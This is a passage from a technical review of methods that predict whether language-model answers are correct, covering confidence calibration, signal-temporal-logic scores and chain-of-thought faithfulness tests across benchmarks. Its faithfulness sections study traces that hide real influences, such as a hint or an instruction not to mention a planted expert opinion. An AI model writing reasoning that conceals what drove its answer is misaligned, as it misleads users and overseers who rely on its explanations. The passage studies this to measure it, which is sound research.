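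The comparison isn't quite fair for the two trained scorers, because their stepwise versions learned from a label for every step, while their whole-response versions had only one label per response. This can't explain the gains of the four untrained scorers on CoQA, but conversation length might. Conversations with more questions have more chances to contain an error, and their worst step also tends to score lower. Comparing the scorers with the number of questions alone as a predictor would have tested this.

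### Confidence as a signal over time

A third approach treats the step confidences as a signal that should follow certain patterns. *Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns with three formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language engineers use to specify how a measured quantity should behave over time. Each formula gives the margin by which a trace satisfies it, with negative margins counted as 0.

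- Eventually confident: some step exceeds a threshold τ. The score is max(cₜ) − τ.
- Always stable: confidence never drops by more than ε. The score is min(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) + ε.
- Locally smooth: confidence never changes by more than δ. The score is δ − max|cₜ − cₜ₋₁|.

The first score is the maximum rule with the constant τ subtracted, so in the eight-step example with τ = 0.6 it is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, whether or not one step drops to 0.5. The other two scores equal ε and δ respectively when confidence is the same at every step, so a trace with confidence 0.2 throughout gets the same score as one with 0.95 throughout.

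Mao and colleagues chose τ, ε and δ with a search on labelled questions. They tested the scores with Qwen-7B on 432 mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, each in three wordings. When the model rated its own steps, the mean gave an ECE of 0.542 and the first formula gave 0.082. But histogram binning, which doesn't use the steps, gave 0.095. When the step confidences came from token probabilities, the mean gave an ECE of 0.141, and most versions of the three formulas did worse.

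This looks like the effect of a fitted constant. Subtracting the right number from the confidence of a far too confident model improves its calibration, whatever the steps contain. The Brier scores support this explanation. Before any correction, the self-ratings of whole answers had an ECE of 0.692 and a Brier score of 0.677, which fits a model that states a confidence of about 0.96 and is right about 27% of the time. If so, stating 0.27 for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.20, slightly better than the best result in the table, 0.218. Mao and colleagues report a best Brier score of 0.056 in the text, but that figure is the method's ECE, and its Brier score was 0.253.

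Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, use a running average instead:

pₜ = δqₜ + (1 − δ)pₜ₋₁,

where qₜ is the confidence of step t, averaged over the tokens most connected to the previous step. Recent steps count most. With δ = 0.5, a drop from 0.95 to 0.5 lowers the final score to 0.73 if it comes at step 8, but only to 0.94 if it comes at step 4. For Qwen3-8B on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, ECE fell from 0.126 with average token probabilities to 0.051. The negative log-likelihood, which like the Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, hardly moved, from 0.552 to 0.549. Better calibration with almost the same total suggests that the running average separated right from wrong answers slightly less well.

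AUROC is the more direct test, because a fitted constant can't improve it. *Confidence over Time*, a follow-up to the temporal-logic study, reports both measures. Its method learns the formulas from labelled traces and converts each margin to a probability with a fitted curve, much like Platt scaling. One of the patterns it learns most often requires every step to exceed a threshold, which is the minimum rule again. The table compares the full method with the plain mean of token probabilities for Qwen3-8B. BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

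| Question set | ECE, mean | ECE, learned formulas | AUROC, mean | AUROC, learned formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 0.200 | 0.035 | 0.718 | 0.735 |
| Exam mathematics | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| BBH | 0.339 | 0.052 | 0.536 | 0.650 |

On CLadder, ECE fell by more than four fifths while AUROC barely rose, and in mathematics AUROC fell. Across three models and four question sets, AUROC changed by 0.03 or less in nine of twelve comparisons. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from fitting, and Platt scaling of the plain mean might have achieved much of it. The main exception is BBH, where AUROC rose by about 0.11 for two of the three models, so the patterns helped separate right from wrong answers. Since BBH mixes many kinds of task, the patterns may partly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

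Fitting can also improve separation if it combines several features. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) track six measures of uncertainty token by token. For each measure, they compute separate averages for the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope, and how closely the values follow a straight line. A logistic regression on these 30 features predicted correct GSM8K answers with AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.807 for five small models. Self-certainty, which needs no fitting, had AUROCs of 0.491 to 0.728.

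Most of the 30 features may be unnecessary. For Qwen2.5, the five features of next-token entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.807 for all 30. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the regression reached 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.519 to 0.672 for the other four models. Grünefeld and colleagues don't compare their results with trace length. Length could affect their features, because the same total fall in uncertainty gives a gentler slope over more tokens.

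## Faithfulness scores and correctness

Faithfulness scores don't use the answer key, so they can predict correctness only if answers that depend on the model's written steps are right more or less often than other answers. Most of the evidence suggests that they are right less often or shows no consistent link. It seems natural to expect them to be right more often, since a model that works through a problem ought to do better than one that guesses and then writes a justification.

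### How researchers score faithfulness

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the most widely used faithfulness tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 reasoning traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice question sets.

In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace off after every sentence and made the model answer from what remained. Suppose a model solves the baker problem correctly in four steps. With no steps it answers 10, after step 1 it answers 6, and from step 2 onwards it answers 8. Steps 3 and 4 didn't affect the answer, so at least that part of the trace may be post-hoc. The score for a question set is roughly the average share of shortened traces that give a different answer from the full trace, so a high score means the answers depended heavily on the steps. Lanham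 and colleagues caution that an explanation can still be faithful when the answer is settled early, or unfaithful when it changes late.

In the inserted-mistake test, a second model adds an error to one sentence of the original model's reasoning, and the original model continues from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the whole population have at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counted this as a changed answer. If the model had instead chosen 7.2%, which is closer to 6%, the test would have recorded no change, even though the model had followed the mistaken step.

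How much the model depended on its steps varied widely between question sets. The early-answering score was 0.44 on AQuA, where the model was right 43% of the time, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, where it was right 96% of the time. Across all eight sets, the model tended to depend more on its steps where it was less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between the score and accuracy.

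A later variant removes one step at a time and uses probabilities instead of changed answers. For a trace with T steps and final answer a,

score = (1/T) Σ | P(a | full trace) − P(a | trace without step i) |.

Suppose two models produce the same correct four-step trace for the baker problem. The table shows the probability that each assigns to the answer 8.

| Step removed | Model that can solve the problem without the steps | Model that needs the steps |
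|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 (36 rolls) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 2 (16 remain) | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 3 (half of 16 is 8) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 4 (8 are left) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Average change | 0.015 | 0.40 |

Both models answer correctly, but the stronger model gets a far lower faithfulness score under step removal. Repetition also lowers the score. If a trace includes 36 − 20 = 16 twice, removing either copy changes little because the other is still there.

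### Should faithful reasoning be correct more often?

The case for expecting a positive link can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. There are questions that a model answers correctly only if it works through steps.
2. The steps can help only if the answer depends on them.
3. When the answer does depend on them, the steps are usually good enough to improve it.
4. So answers that depend on their steps are right more often than answers that don't.

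Premise 1 is well supported. Lanham and colleagues found that writing a trace raised their model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%. They also tested a possible exception to premise 2, that a trace helps only by giving the model more text to compute over. Accuracy didn't rise when they replaced the traces with rows of dots, so the content of the steps seems to matter.

Premise 3 is weaker. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, answers depended on the reasoning steps more than they did on any other set except AQuA. Yet the steps raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, so they must have spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected. When a model relies on its steps, errors in them carry into its answer, as in the baker's trace that used 14 instead of 16.

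Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because models depend on their steps mostly when questions are hard. Suppose a model answers 60 easy questions and is right 95% of the time with or without steps. It also answers 40 hard questions and is right 50% of the time with steps, but would be right only 10% of the time without them. The easy questions get low faithfulness scores because removing the steps changes nothing, and 57 of the 60 answers are right. The hard questions get high scores, and only 20 of the 40 answers are right. The steps made the model five times as accurate on the hard questions, but answers with high scores are still more likely to be wrong than answers with low scores. As a predictor of correctness, the score would have an AUROC of 0.20.

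The argument is stronger when comparing several responses to the same hard question. In the example, responses that used the steps would be right 50% of the time and the others 10%. Testing this requires many responses per question from one model, but the two most detailed studies below compare answers to different questions.

### Accuracy and faithfulness across models

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examines the simplest of these tests, in which a model answers each question with and without a trace. The unfaithfulness score is the share of questions on which the two answers match. Lanham and colleagues had used this test as a less compute-intensive substitute for their others and found that, above 13 billion parameters, larger models looked less faithful.

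The simple version is flawed because a weak model that always picks option A gives matching answers every time and so looks completely unfaithful. Bentham and colleagues therefore divided the share of matching answers by a second share. To get the second share, they shuffled the options, asked the question again without a trace, and counted how often the model picked the same letter as before.

Three families of open models were tested on the same eight question sets. The original faithfulness score had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025). The normalised score had a much stronger one (R² = 0.740), and more accurate models scored as less faithful.

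The formula probably produces much of this relation. A model that always picks A has a normalised score of 1/1 = 1, and one that guesses at random among four options has 0.25/0.25 = 1. A model that knows every answer gives the same answer with and without a trace every time, but after the options are shuffled, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so the model's score is 1/0.25 = 4. The normalised score therefore rises with a model's ability to answer without a trace, which is weak evidence of whether its traces describe its reasoning accurately.

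Each data point in this comparison is one model on one question set, so the results can't show whether a faithfulness score separates a single model's right answers from its wrong ones. Models with the same accuracy can also have different faithfulness scores. In Mehta (2026), *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved 78 of 100 GSM8K problems, but the trace changed the answer 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude. Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta drew five samples per problem, which shouldn't happen when each sample is scored separately, so these numbers may not be reliable.

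### Correctness and the experts' labels

To study single answers, researchers need to know which traces are faithful, and FaithCoT-Bench provides expert labels. Shen and colleagues took 100 questions each from AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Two experts labelled the traces and discussed the ones they disagreed on.

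Their counts for the four classes of trace imply a moderate link between faithfulness and correctness. Of the 794 faithful traces, 76% had a correct answer, compared with 48% of the 389 unfaithful ones. As a predictor of correct answers, the experts' label would have an AUROC of 0.64.

Question difficulty may explain part of the link between faithfulness and correctness. On LogiQA, the experts marked 18% of traces on easy questions as unfaithful and 38% on hard ones, and models also make more mistakes on hard questions. The link also doesn't hold across models. On AQuA, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but more of its traces were unfaithful (26% against 22%).

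Shen and colleagues tested eleven automatic methods for detecting unfaithful traces and found that language models acting as judges did best. They did not report results separately for correct and wrong answers.

### The 2026 audit

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) did that analysis in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They first found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. They worked out which code was which by comparing the stored answers with the answer key, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. Anyone relying on the old version would have attributed the results for correct answers to wrong ones.

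The public data contain more traces than Shen and colleagues counted in their paper, and some labels have changed.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

In the newer data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) have wrong answers, compared with 52% according to the counts in the original paper. In both versions, unfaithful traces have wrong answers more often than traces in general. The experts' label would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.66 in the newer data, almost the same as in the original data.

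#### Predicting the experts' label

Most of the AUROCs in the audit measure how well a score predicts the experts' faithfulness label, not how well it predicts correctness. The table covers 633 traces by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the two models for which the benchmark provides step-removal scores. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the score tends to rate unfaithful traces as less faithful, as intended.

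| Score | All traces | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Change in the answer from step to step | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of steps without support from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Trace length | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | not applicable | not applicable |

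The last row is included for comparison and can't be used in practice, because it requires the answer key. Someone who knew only which answers were wrong could identify unfaithful traces at least as well as any score except the judge's.

Step removal did worse than chance on all traces, with a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.389. It gave the lowest average score to traces that the experts considered faithful and that ended in the right answer.

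| Class of trace | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|
| Correct and faithful | 0.230 |
| Wrong and faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong and unfaithful | 0.397 |
| Correct and unfaithful | 0.405 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, as in the left-hand column of the baker example. If the model can't derive the answer and has written a justification around it, the justification may no longer lead to that answer once a step is removed. On this view, step removal measures how much an answer depends on the written steps, and that dependence can be strongest when the reasoning is least genuine.

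They also conclude that these automatic scores, apart from the judge's, largely detect wrong answers rather than unfaithful reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for step removal, whose reversed result is slightly stronger among correct answers alone (0.333) than in the full set (0.349). Differences in correctness can't explain a result among answers that are all correct. The conclusion fits the results for wrong answers better, since only the judge's score differed reliably from chance there, although the intervals are wide enough to hide a modest effect. The count of unsupported steps seems to get its predictive power mostly from trace length, since the share of unsupported steps was no better than chance.

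#### Predicting correctness

Angdembay and colleagues don't report an AUROC for step removal as a predictor of correctness, but they do report average scores for each class of traces. Weighted by the number of traces in each class, the average score is about 0.27 for correct answers and 0.39 for wrong ones. A user who took a high score as a sign of a correct answer would therefore tend to trust wrong answers more than correct ones.

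The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each response's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100 after reading the question, the options and the full response, but not the answer key. Across all 1,303 traces, its rating predicted the experts' labels with an AUROC of 0.782. It predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, about as well as the experts' labels did.

An AUROC of 0.684 is useful but modest, and the judge may have achieved it by partly working out the answers itself. If so, asking the judge directly whether the answer is right would be a more sensible way to get the same information. The audit doesn't compare the two methods.

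#### Tests without annotators

Angdembay and colleagues also built a set of traces that needed no expert labels. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B mathematics questions and selected those each model got wrong. They then asked these questions again with a hint that suggested the correct answer, for example that the user thought the answer was 221 but wasn't sure. If the model gave that answer and its trace didn't mention the hint, they labelled the trace unfaithful. For comparison, they used traces from questions the model had answered correctly without a hint.

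Every trace in this test ends in the right answer, so correctness can't affect the result. Step removal again ranked traces in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

This supports their explanation of the reversal more than it supports the experts' labels. The comparison traces all come from questions the model could solve unaided, where their explanation already predicts low scores. Many of the hinted traces may also be genuine. When Angdembay and colleagues ran Llama again without the hint, it solved 59% of the questions it had supposedly needed the hint for.

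They also trained classifiers on the models' hidden activations. For Llama, a classifier separated faithful from unfaithful wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.67 on new traces, so its activations contain some information that most of the other scores don't capture. For Qwen, they found a reliable signal among correct answers but not among wrong ones. Classifiers trained on one group of answers didn't work on the other. It may therefore be hard to find a single internal measure of faithfulness that applies to both correct and wrong answers.

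### Did the annotators know which answers were right?

Someone who knows an answer is wrong will look harder for faults in the trace, and may mark it as unfaithful when the model was simply mistaken. This could produce both the 69% and the link between the experts' labels and correctness.

Shen and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the trace reflects the model's reasoning, regardless of whether the answer is right. Their instructions list the question, the trace and the final answer as material to read, but don't specify whether annotators could also see the answer key. Even without it, experts could solve many of the algebra problems themselves. Some of the signs they looked for, such as nonsensical algebra, are also signs of a wrong answer.

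Angdembay and colleagues accept that annotators plausibly knew which answers were right, but reply that their results for right and wrong answers hold whether they use the benchmark's four-class code or its separate yes/no label for unfaithfulness. They also point to the hint experiment, which used no annotators and in which all answers were correct.

The first reply is weak because the yes/no label agrees with the four-class code on 95.7% of traces and comes from the same annotation effort, so it would contain the same bias. The second is stronger, but it supports only the finding that step removal points the wrong way. It doesn't show that unfaithful reasoning really is more common behind wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues concede this and limit their claim about wrong answers to the benchmark's annotations. The AUROC of 0.66 for the experts' label is therefore best read as an upper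 estimate of the link between faithfulness and correctness on these questions.

### Depending on the right steps

Step removal treats all dependence on the trace as a good sign. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, ask instead whether the model depends on the steps that logically support what it writes next. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who compared steps with those in correct solutions.)

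Another language model first reads the trace and lists, for each step and for the final answer, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. The researchers then compare the original model's predictions in three situations: with all earlier steps available, with only the supporting steps, and with only the question. If the predictions change when the model loses the steps outside the supporting set, it was using something that the logic of the trace doesn't account for. Unfaithfulness is the share of the total dependence that is of this kind:

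unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the supporting steps / total dependence on earlier steps.

In the baker problem, the final answer follows from step 4 alone. Suppose hiding steps 1 to 3 changes the prediction of the answer by 0.05, and then hiding step 4 as well changes it by another 0.95. These changes are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The unfaithfulness of the answer is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05.

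The researchers calculate this score for the final answer alone and for the whole trace. To test the score, they told Qwen3-30B that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 0.031 to 0.050 on MATH and from 0.029 to 0.062 on Omni-MATH-2, a harder mathematics set, so the score responds to some hidden influences.

#### Associations with correctness and with uncertainty

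Liu and colleagues report Cliff's delta. Positive values mean that wrong answers have higher unfaithfulness scores than correct ones. The last column gives the rank correlation between answer unfaithfulness and the entropy of the answer tokens, a measure of the model's uncertainty when it wrote the answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA is a set of multi-hop questions with documents attached.

| Model and question set | Delta, final answer | Delta, whole trace | Correlation of answer score with entropy |
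|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, MATH | −0.124 | 0.188 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-30B, Omni-MATH-2 | −0.121 | 0.147 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-30B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.253 | −0.181 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH-2 | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.056 | −0.054 | 0.426 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MATH | 0.160 | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Ministral-3-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.070 | −0.249 | 0.330 |
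| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | −0.023 | 0.173 | 0.389 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | −0.025 | 0.183 | 0.347 |

For Qwen3-30B, the relationship between the score and answer correctness reverses between mathematics and multi-hop questions. When the score is used to flag wrong answers, its AUROC is 0.44 on both mathematics sets and 0.63 on multi-hop questions, where 0.5 is chance. The smaller Qwen model doesn't show this reversal, and for Llama the score gives almost no information about correctness on either set.

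Liu and colleagues conclude that neither version of the score has a consistently clear association with correctness. That is true across the whole table, but the whole-trace score is fairly consistent in mathematics, where all six deltas are positive, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.61. Trace length might explain this weak signal, because a longer trace has more earlier steps outside each supporting set, and long traces more often end in wrong answers. On multi-hop questions, the whole-trace association is negative for three of the four models.

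The two parts of the answer-level score are more informative than their ratio. In nine of the ten rows, the final answer depended more on its supporting steps when it was wrong than when it was right. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, the delta for this dependence was 0.525, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting wrong answers. Liu and colleagues define this kind of dependence as faithful, so the result agrees with the step-removal averages in the audit. Dependence beyond the supporting steps was also higher for wrong answers in nine of ten rows. The unfaithfulness score divides this second kind of dependence by the total, and both tend to be higher for wrong answers, so the score itself can be higher or lower for them.

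The correlation with entropy is positive in every row, but part of it probably comes from how the two measures are calculated. If a model is almost certain of its answer both with the full trace and with only the supporting steps, its two sets of probabilities are nearly identical, so both the entropy and the dependence beyond the supporting steps are close to 0.

A score can track entropy closely without predicting correctness well. If a model writes "14 − 7 = 7 rolls" when the problem calls for a different calculation, it will be nearly certain of 7, and its answer will depend on that step, as it should, but the answer will be wrong. Someone who wants to measure uncertainty can also calculate entropy directly from the same probabilities, without a second model to identify which steps support which.

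Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to be more faithful and to avoid steps that don't lead to the answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered whole-trace unfaithfulness on MATH from 0.198 to 0.183 and raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.8%. On Omni-MATH-2, unfaithfulness fell from 0.221 to 0.209 and accuracy stayed at 35.9%. These changes are too small to show whether more faithful reasoning produces more correct answers, but they don't suggest a large effect.

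### When a faithfulness score can replace confidence

A faithfulness score can be used in place of confidence if it has been shown to predict correct answers for the same model on the same kind of question. The test has to establish the direction of the association as well as its strength, because the direction can change between datasets. For Qwen3-30B, low unfaithfulness scores were associated with wrong answers on MATH, but using them to predict wrong answers on the multi-hop questions gives an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than ignoring the score.

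A faithfulness score should also predict correctness better than measures that take less computation. Step removal on an eight-step trace requires computing the answer's probability in nine contexts, while trace length and answer entropy come with the response. Neither Angdembay and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether adding a faithfulness score to these measures, or to an agreement score, improves predictions of correctness.

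The most promising use of an early-answering test is to treat a finding of unfaithful reasoning as evidence that the answer is correct, which is the reverse of the intended use. The test compares the answer a model gives without a reasoning trace to the answer it gives with one. If they match, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful, but the model has also reached the same answer in two ways. The result is therefore an agreement score based on only two answers, and agreement usually favours correct answers. Like other agreement scores, it fails when the model repeats the same error.

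Faithfulness scores are more useful for deciding whether to rely on the explanation. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly picks "swallow" with almost complete confidence, but its trace includes the claim that bats lay eggs. A perfect predictor of correctness would not have flagged this response, even though the trace would mislead a student learning biology from it. Xiong and colleagues therefore score how well the trace supports the answer separately from the model's confidence, and train the model to avoid confidence that exceeds this support.

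## Arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks compared

For one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the relationship between faithfulness scores and correct answers reversed between mathematics and multi-hop questions. Confidence scores rarely reverse, but how well they predict correct answers also depends on the kind of question. They often separate right from wrong answers better in arithmetic than elsewhere, but they are not reliably better calibrated there. In most comparisons, the answer format changes along with the subject.

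### An early comparison

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on several types of question. The arithmetic sets are GSM8K and SVAMP, which has shorter word problems. The commonsense sets are StrategyQA and Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. They prompted each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Each table cell gives the AUROC of the stated confidence, then its ECE.

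| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.512 / 0.827 | 0.517 / 0.350 | 0.493 / 0.418 | 0.553 / 0.420 |
| Vicuna | 0.521 / 0.760 | 0.463 / 0.707 | 0.509 / 0.425 | 0.536 / 0.375 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.588 / 0.718 | 0.521 / 0.364 | 0.560 / 0.262 | 0.485 / 0.388 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.650 / 0.660 | 0.632 / 0.224 | 0.528 / 0.260 | 0.432 / 0.251 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 / 0.310 | 0.567 / 0.107 | 0.553 / 0.161 | 0.600 / 0.154 |

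The three weakest models were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers on every set. GPT-3.5 did this better in arithmetic than in commonsense, but GPT-4 clearly did so only on GSM8K. All five models were worst calibrated on GSM8K. Of the eight sets in the study, GPT-4 had both its best AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, and its worst ECE, which measures calibration error, on GSM8K.

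A reasoning trace changed both results. The next table shows what happened when GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before answering.

| | GSM8K accuracy | AUROC | ECE | StrategyQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 28% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 65.8% | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| With a trace | 80.3% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 67.9% | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Without a trace, GSM8K had a better AUROC than StrategyQA but a worse ECE, and with a trace both rankings reversed. The ECE changed because accuracy changed, while GPT-3.5's confidence hardly did. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-3.5's mean confidence was about 94% without a trace and 90% with one on GSM8K, and 92% and 90% on StrategyQA. With a trace, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was 0.064 and its confidence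 scores could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Agreement scores improved the prediction of correct answers much more on GSM8K than on StrategyQA. Xiong and colleagues sampled five responses with reasoning traces from GPT-3.5 and compared their agreement score with the confidence stated in a single response.

| Question set | Answer format | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement |
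|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | open number | 0.548 | 0.927 | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| StrategyQA | yes/no | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.220 | 0.233 |
| Date Understanding | several options | 0.574 | 0.668 | 0.234 | 0.170 |
| Professional Law | four options | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.397 | 0.260 |
| Business Ethics | four options | 0.560 | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.207 |

This is the best-known evidence that agreement predicts correct answers best in arithmetic, but it comes from one arithmetic set, GSM8K, because the paper reports no agreement scores for SVAMP. GSM8K is also the only set here with open answers, and StrategyQA, the only commonsense set, is the only one with yes/no answers, so the table can't show whether the subject or the answer format made the difference. The same problem applies to the results for GPT-4 with a prompt that asked for several guesses, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.844 on GSM8K,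 0.654 on StrategyQA and 0.603 on Sports Understanding.

Weighting each of GPT-3.5's five votes by its stated confidence raised the AUROC on StrategyQA from 0.608 to 0.662 and left GSM8K almost unchanged at 0.925. StrategyQA's five yes/no votes can produce only a few different agreement scores, so stated confidence has more to add. With GPT-4, the same weighting lowered the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than chance, and Xiong and colleagues don't explain the drop.

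Later results on GSM8K are lower than 0.927. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.54 across four small models, and agreement had 0.53 to 0.75. Agreement had the higher AUROC for every model, but for one it was barely better than chance.

### Mathematics and other exam subjects

Yoon and colleagues, whose comparison of reasoning and ordinary models appears above, divided each of their two multiple-choice exams into a Math part and a Non-Math part. The Non-Math part covers the other exam subjects, and most of its questions need specialist knowledge, so it is not a commonsense benchmark. The comparison is still useful because both parts of an exam have the same format. Cells again give AUROC, then ECE, for the reasoning models. The table omits Qwen3, whose results duplicate QwQ's.

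| Model | MMLU-Pro, Math | MMLU-Pro, Non-Math | SuperGPQA, Math | SuperGPQA, Non-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.842 / 0.105 | 0.654 / 0.039 | 0.677 / 0.115 | 0.537 / 0.245 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.824 / 0.086 | 0.679 / 0.030 | 0.647 / 0.088 | 0.593 / 0.186 |
| QwQ | 0.871 / 0.047 | 0.687 / 0.137 | 0.664 / 0.118 | 0.581 / 0.256 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.783 / 0.072 | 0.648 / 0.124 | 0.633 / 0.112 | 0.572 / 0.327 |
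| EXAONE-Deep | 0.776 / 0.036 | 0.648 / 0.191 | 0.645 / 0.205 | 0.542 / 0.396 |

AUROC was higher in mathematics in all ten comparisons. The four ordinary models showed the same pattern on both exams, which means long reasoning traces didn't cause it. ECE was lower in mathematics in eight of the ten comparisons; the exceptions were R1-Distill and OR1-Preview on MMLU-Pro.

Those two models were probably underconfident. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so R1-Distill's was no more than 0.69 on the Non-Math part of MMLU-Pro and 0.71 on the Math part of SuperGPQA. On the Math part of MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 0.785, it would have needed a mean confidence of about 0.89 to be overconfident by 0.105. That would be a large jump for a model whose confidence varied so little elsewhere. Compared with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, R1-Distill's Brier score was still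 better in mathematics (28% lower) than in other subjects (only 7% lower).

Part of the AUROC advantage on calculation questions may come from cases where the model's answer isn't among the options, which signals an error. These cases are far more common in calculation than in subjects such as law.

### Mathematics, logic and recall

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) found worse calibration in mathematics than in factual recall. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles. Each model then received its own answer in a separate prompt and gave a probability that the answer was correct.

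| | Trivia | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AUROC | 0.606 ± 0.051 | 0.751 ± 0.048 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4, ECE | 0.194 ± 0.021 | 0.315 ± 0.045 | 0.286 ± 0.041 |
| Claude, AUROC | 0.703 ± 0.046 | 0.791 ± 0.085 | 0.695 ± 0.049 |
| Claude, ECE | 0.077 ± 0.024 | 0.108 ± 0.064 | 0.472 ± 0.053 |

GPT-5.4's confidence separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics than in trivia, but its ECE was also 0.12 higher in mathematics. Its mathematics scores are therefore more useful for ranking answers but less reliable as probabilities. Its Brier score in mathematics was 0.330, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every answer. For Claude, the intervals for trivia and mathematics overlap on both discrimination and ECE, so the only clear result is its poor calibration on logic puzzles.

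These problems differ from school arithmetic, and trivia questions don't test common sense. Kale also capped each response at 450 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematical solution. If the cap cut off many solutions before they reached an answer, it would have lowered accuracy and could have raised ECE in mathematics and logic but not in trivia.

Token-probability scores can also separate correct from incorrect answers better on factual recall than on mathematics or common sense. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026), a score based on token entropy had an AUROC of 0.805 on TriviaQA, 0.647 on MGSM (GSM8K problems in several languages), 0.628 on MATH and 0.599 on CommonsenseQA. Its AUROC was only 0.03 to 0.05 higher on the two mathematics sets than on CommonsenseQA. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.681 on MATH but only 0.508 on MGSM, close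 to its 0.501 on CommonsenseQA.

The scores therefore separate correct from incorrect answers fairly consistently better on arithmetic than on commonsense and exam questions, though not always better than on recall questions. They are not consistently better calibrated on arithmetic.

### Lucky guesses

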